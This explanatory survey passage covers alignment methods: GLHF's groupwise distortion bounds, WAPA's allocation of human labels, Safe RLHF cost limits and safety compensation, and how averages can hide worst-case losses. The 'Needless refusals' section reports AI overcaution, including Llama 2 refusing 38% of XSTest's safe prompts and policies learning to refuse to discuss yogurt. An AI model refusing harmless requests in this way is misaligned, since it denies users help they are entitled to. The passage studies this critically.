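The same welfare floor can be easy to meet for one group and impossible for another. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* avoids this problem by comparing each group's welfare with what its own best fixed lottery would give it. A group's distortion is the welfare from that lottery divided by the welfare the group actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the policy gives the group as much welfare as its best lottery would, and 1.25 means it gives 80% as much.

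The paper's algorithm, GLHF, learns one policy from a single comparison per user. It keeps a lottery for each group and gives each user a mixture of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1, then with enough data every group's distortion is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1},$$

where $\beta$ here measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. The limit is 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and 2.07 at $\beta=4$. It grows because very reliable choices reveal the order of someone's preferences but not their strength.

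In one experiment, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. In another, a language model rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, under 16 different personas. The researchers used the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), the main baseline, looks for a single lottery that no other beats on average in pairwise comparisons. The table shows the average distortion of the worst group:

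| | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | **1.08** | **1.07** |
| GLHF for the whole population | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both methods that gave everyone the same lottery produced higher average welfare than a uniformly random choice, but they made several groups worse off. Reporting only the average would have hidden those losses. GLHF had lower distortion than NLHF in every group, so protecting one group left no other worse off than under NLHF. This was possible because GLHF treated different people differently, as in the last row of the earlier table of losses. The tests involved only four or six options, and the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgment after seeing some of the data.

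### The price of extra feedback for one group

Developers also decide whose preferences to protect when they buy labels. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, an AI model labels every comparison, and people then supply the true labels for 20% of them. A person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. The method, WAPA, estimates which new labels would most increase

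$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+0.5)^{\rho}}{\rho}.$$

At $\rho=1$, with equal weights, this maximizes the average. Lower values of $\rho$ favor people whose labels are less accurate, and very low values lead to the max-min allocation. At $\rho=-5$, the same improvement counts about 59% more for a person with a utility of 0.75 than for someone with a utility of 0.85. The developer can also raise the weights $w_i$ of a target group.

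The paper reports the average, the worst-served tenth of people and the target group side by side. For its simulated African personas, with utilities in percent:

| | Average | Worst tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random 20% labeled by people | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, maximizing the average | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double weight on the target group and ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

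Across the four main datasets, the last setting raised the target group's score by 3.7 to 4.1 points and lowered the average by 0.1 to 0.2. That is a small loss, but the target group was a random tenth of the personas, and helping it usually made the worst-served tenth slightly worse off. After DPO training, the choice of priorities mattered much less. In tests of four settings on two datasets, each of the three measures varied by at most 0.13 points for the personas seen in training. Better labels for a group therefore did not guarantee a clearly better policy for it.

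### Limits on harm

Developers often treat safety as a requirement rather than as one more quality to trade against helpfulness. Safe RLHF, which Dai and co-authors introduced in 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, which gives harmful responses positive costs. It then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Very safe answers to some prompts can therefore offset harmful answers to others. Suppose the limit is zero and policy 1 has a cost of −1 on 95 prompts and +10 on the other five, while policy 2 has a cost of −0.1 on all 100:

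| | Average cost | Prompts over the limit | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | −0.45 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Policy 2 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.1 |

Both policies meet the average limit, and policy 1 looks safer. Peng and co-authors named this problem "safety compensation" in 2024. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization, applies the limit to every prompt by penalizing only the part of each cost above the limit. CVaR fine-tuning instead limits or improves the average of the worst cases. A CVaR limit over the worst 10% of prompts rejects policy 1 but still allows some compensation within that 10%. As the fraction shrinks, the CVaR limit approaches a limit on every prompt.

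A limit on expected cost can miss rare harmful responses even if it applies to every prompt. If a policy answers a prompt safely 999 times in 1,000, at a cost of −1 each time, and harmfully once, at a cost of 100, the expected cost is −0.90. To exclude the harmful answer, the limit has to apply to individual responses or to their worst tail.

### Needless refusals

Stricter limits on harm do not always cause more needless refusals, which are refusals of requests the model could have answered safely. Under an average limit, refusing a harmless request can lower the average cost, which allows a harmful answer elsewhere. A rectified cost removes that incentive because a reply with a cost of −5 counts the same as one with −1. If every prompt has a reply that is both safe and as helpful as any other, limiting harm on every prompt gives up no helpfulness.

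Much of the lost helpfulness comes from uncertainty about which requests are dangerous. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous, and one policy refuses 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones, while a stricter policy refuses 99% and 20%. Per 10,000 requests, the stricter policy gives 9 fewer harmful answers and makes 1,485 more needless refusals, or 165 for each harmful answer it prevents. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for instructions that could kill many people but not for rude jokes. A single limit on every prompt applies the same tradeoff to both unless the cost model scores them very differently.

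The cost model's errors also matter more under a strict limit. If it overrates the harm of a harmless topic, the policy can still discuss that topic and meet an average limit, but a limit on every prompt forces the policy to avoid it. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, policies learned to refuse to discuss yogurt from a reward model with a similar error.

Dai and co-authors reported in 2023 that three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced harmful responses on their test prompts from 53% to about 2%, and that human judges also found the final model more helpful. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, had no preference training, so this comparison does not show how much helpfulness the safety limit gave up. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same model trained for helpfulness alone. A safety test that contains only dangerous prompts would also miss lost helpfulness, because a model that refuses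 everything would get a perfect score. XSTest, released the same year by Röttger and co-authors, includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In one setting, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. The prompts were written to provoke such mistakes, so the rate on ordinary requests should be much lower.

### Reporting the average and the worst case together

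Some robust preference papers report enough to calculate both the loss in average helpfulness and the gain in worst-case performance. Jian and Yang give average and worst-group accuracy for every method and shift, and Chakraborty and colleagues give MaxMin-RLHF's win rates for each group. Liu and colleagues report the true reward next to the worst-case reward.

Other papers emphasize either average or worst-case results. Xu and colleagues' leaderboard results are average scores on standard benchmarks, so they measure general ability but not protection against a shift in users' preferences. Wang and colleagues' main comparison likewise uses average judge scores, although their method minimizes worst-case regret. Ramesh and colleagues' main results on survey questions are for the worst-served country, so a developer can't tell from them whether accuracy for the other countries stayed the same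 or fell by several points.

The gap between groups is the least informative number to report alone, because it can shrink even when both groups become less accurate. If two groups start with accuracies of 80% and 70%, the gap shrinks to 2 points whether they end at 76% and 74% or at 70% and 68%.

An average can also hide the loss in helpfulness if its weights differ from the groups' shares of users. Suppose a robust method lowers accuracy by 2 points for a group with 80% of the users and raises it by 4 points for the other 20%. Average accuracy rises by 1 point on a test set with equal numbers from each group, but falls by 0.8 points across the product's actual users.
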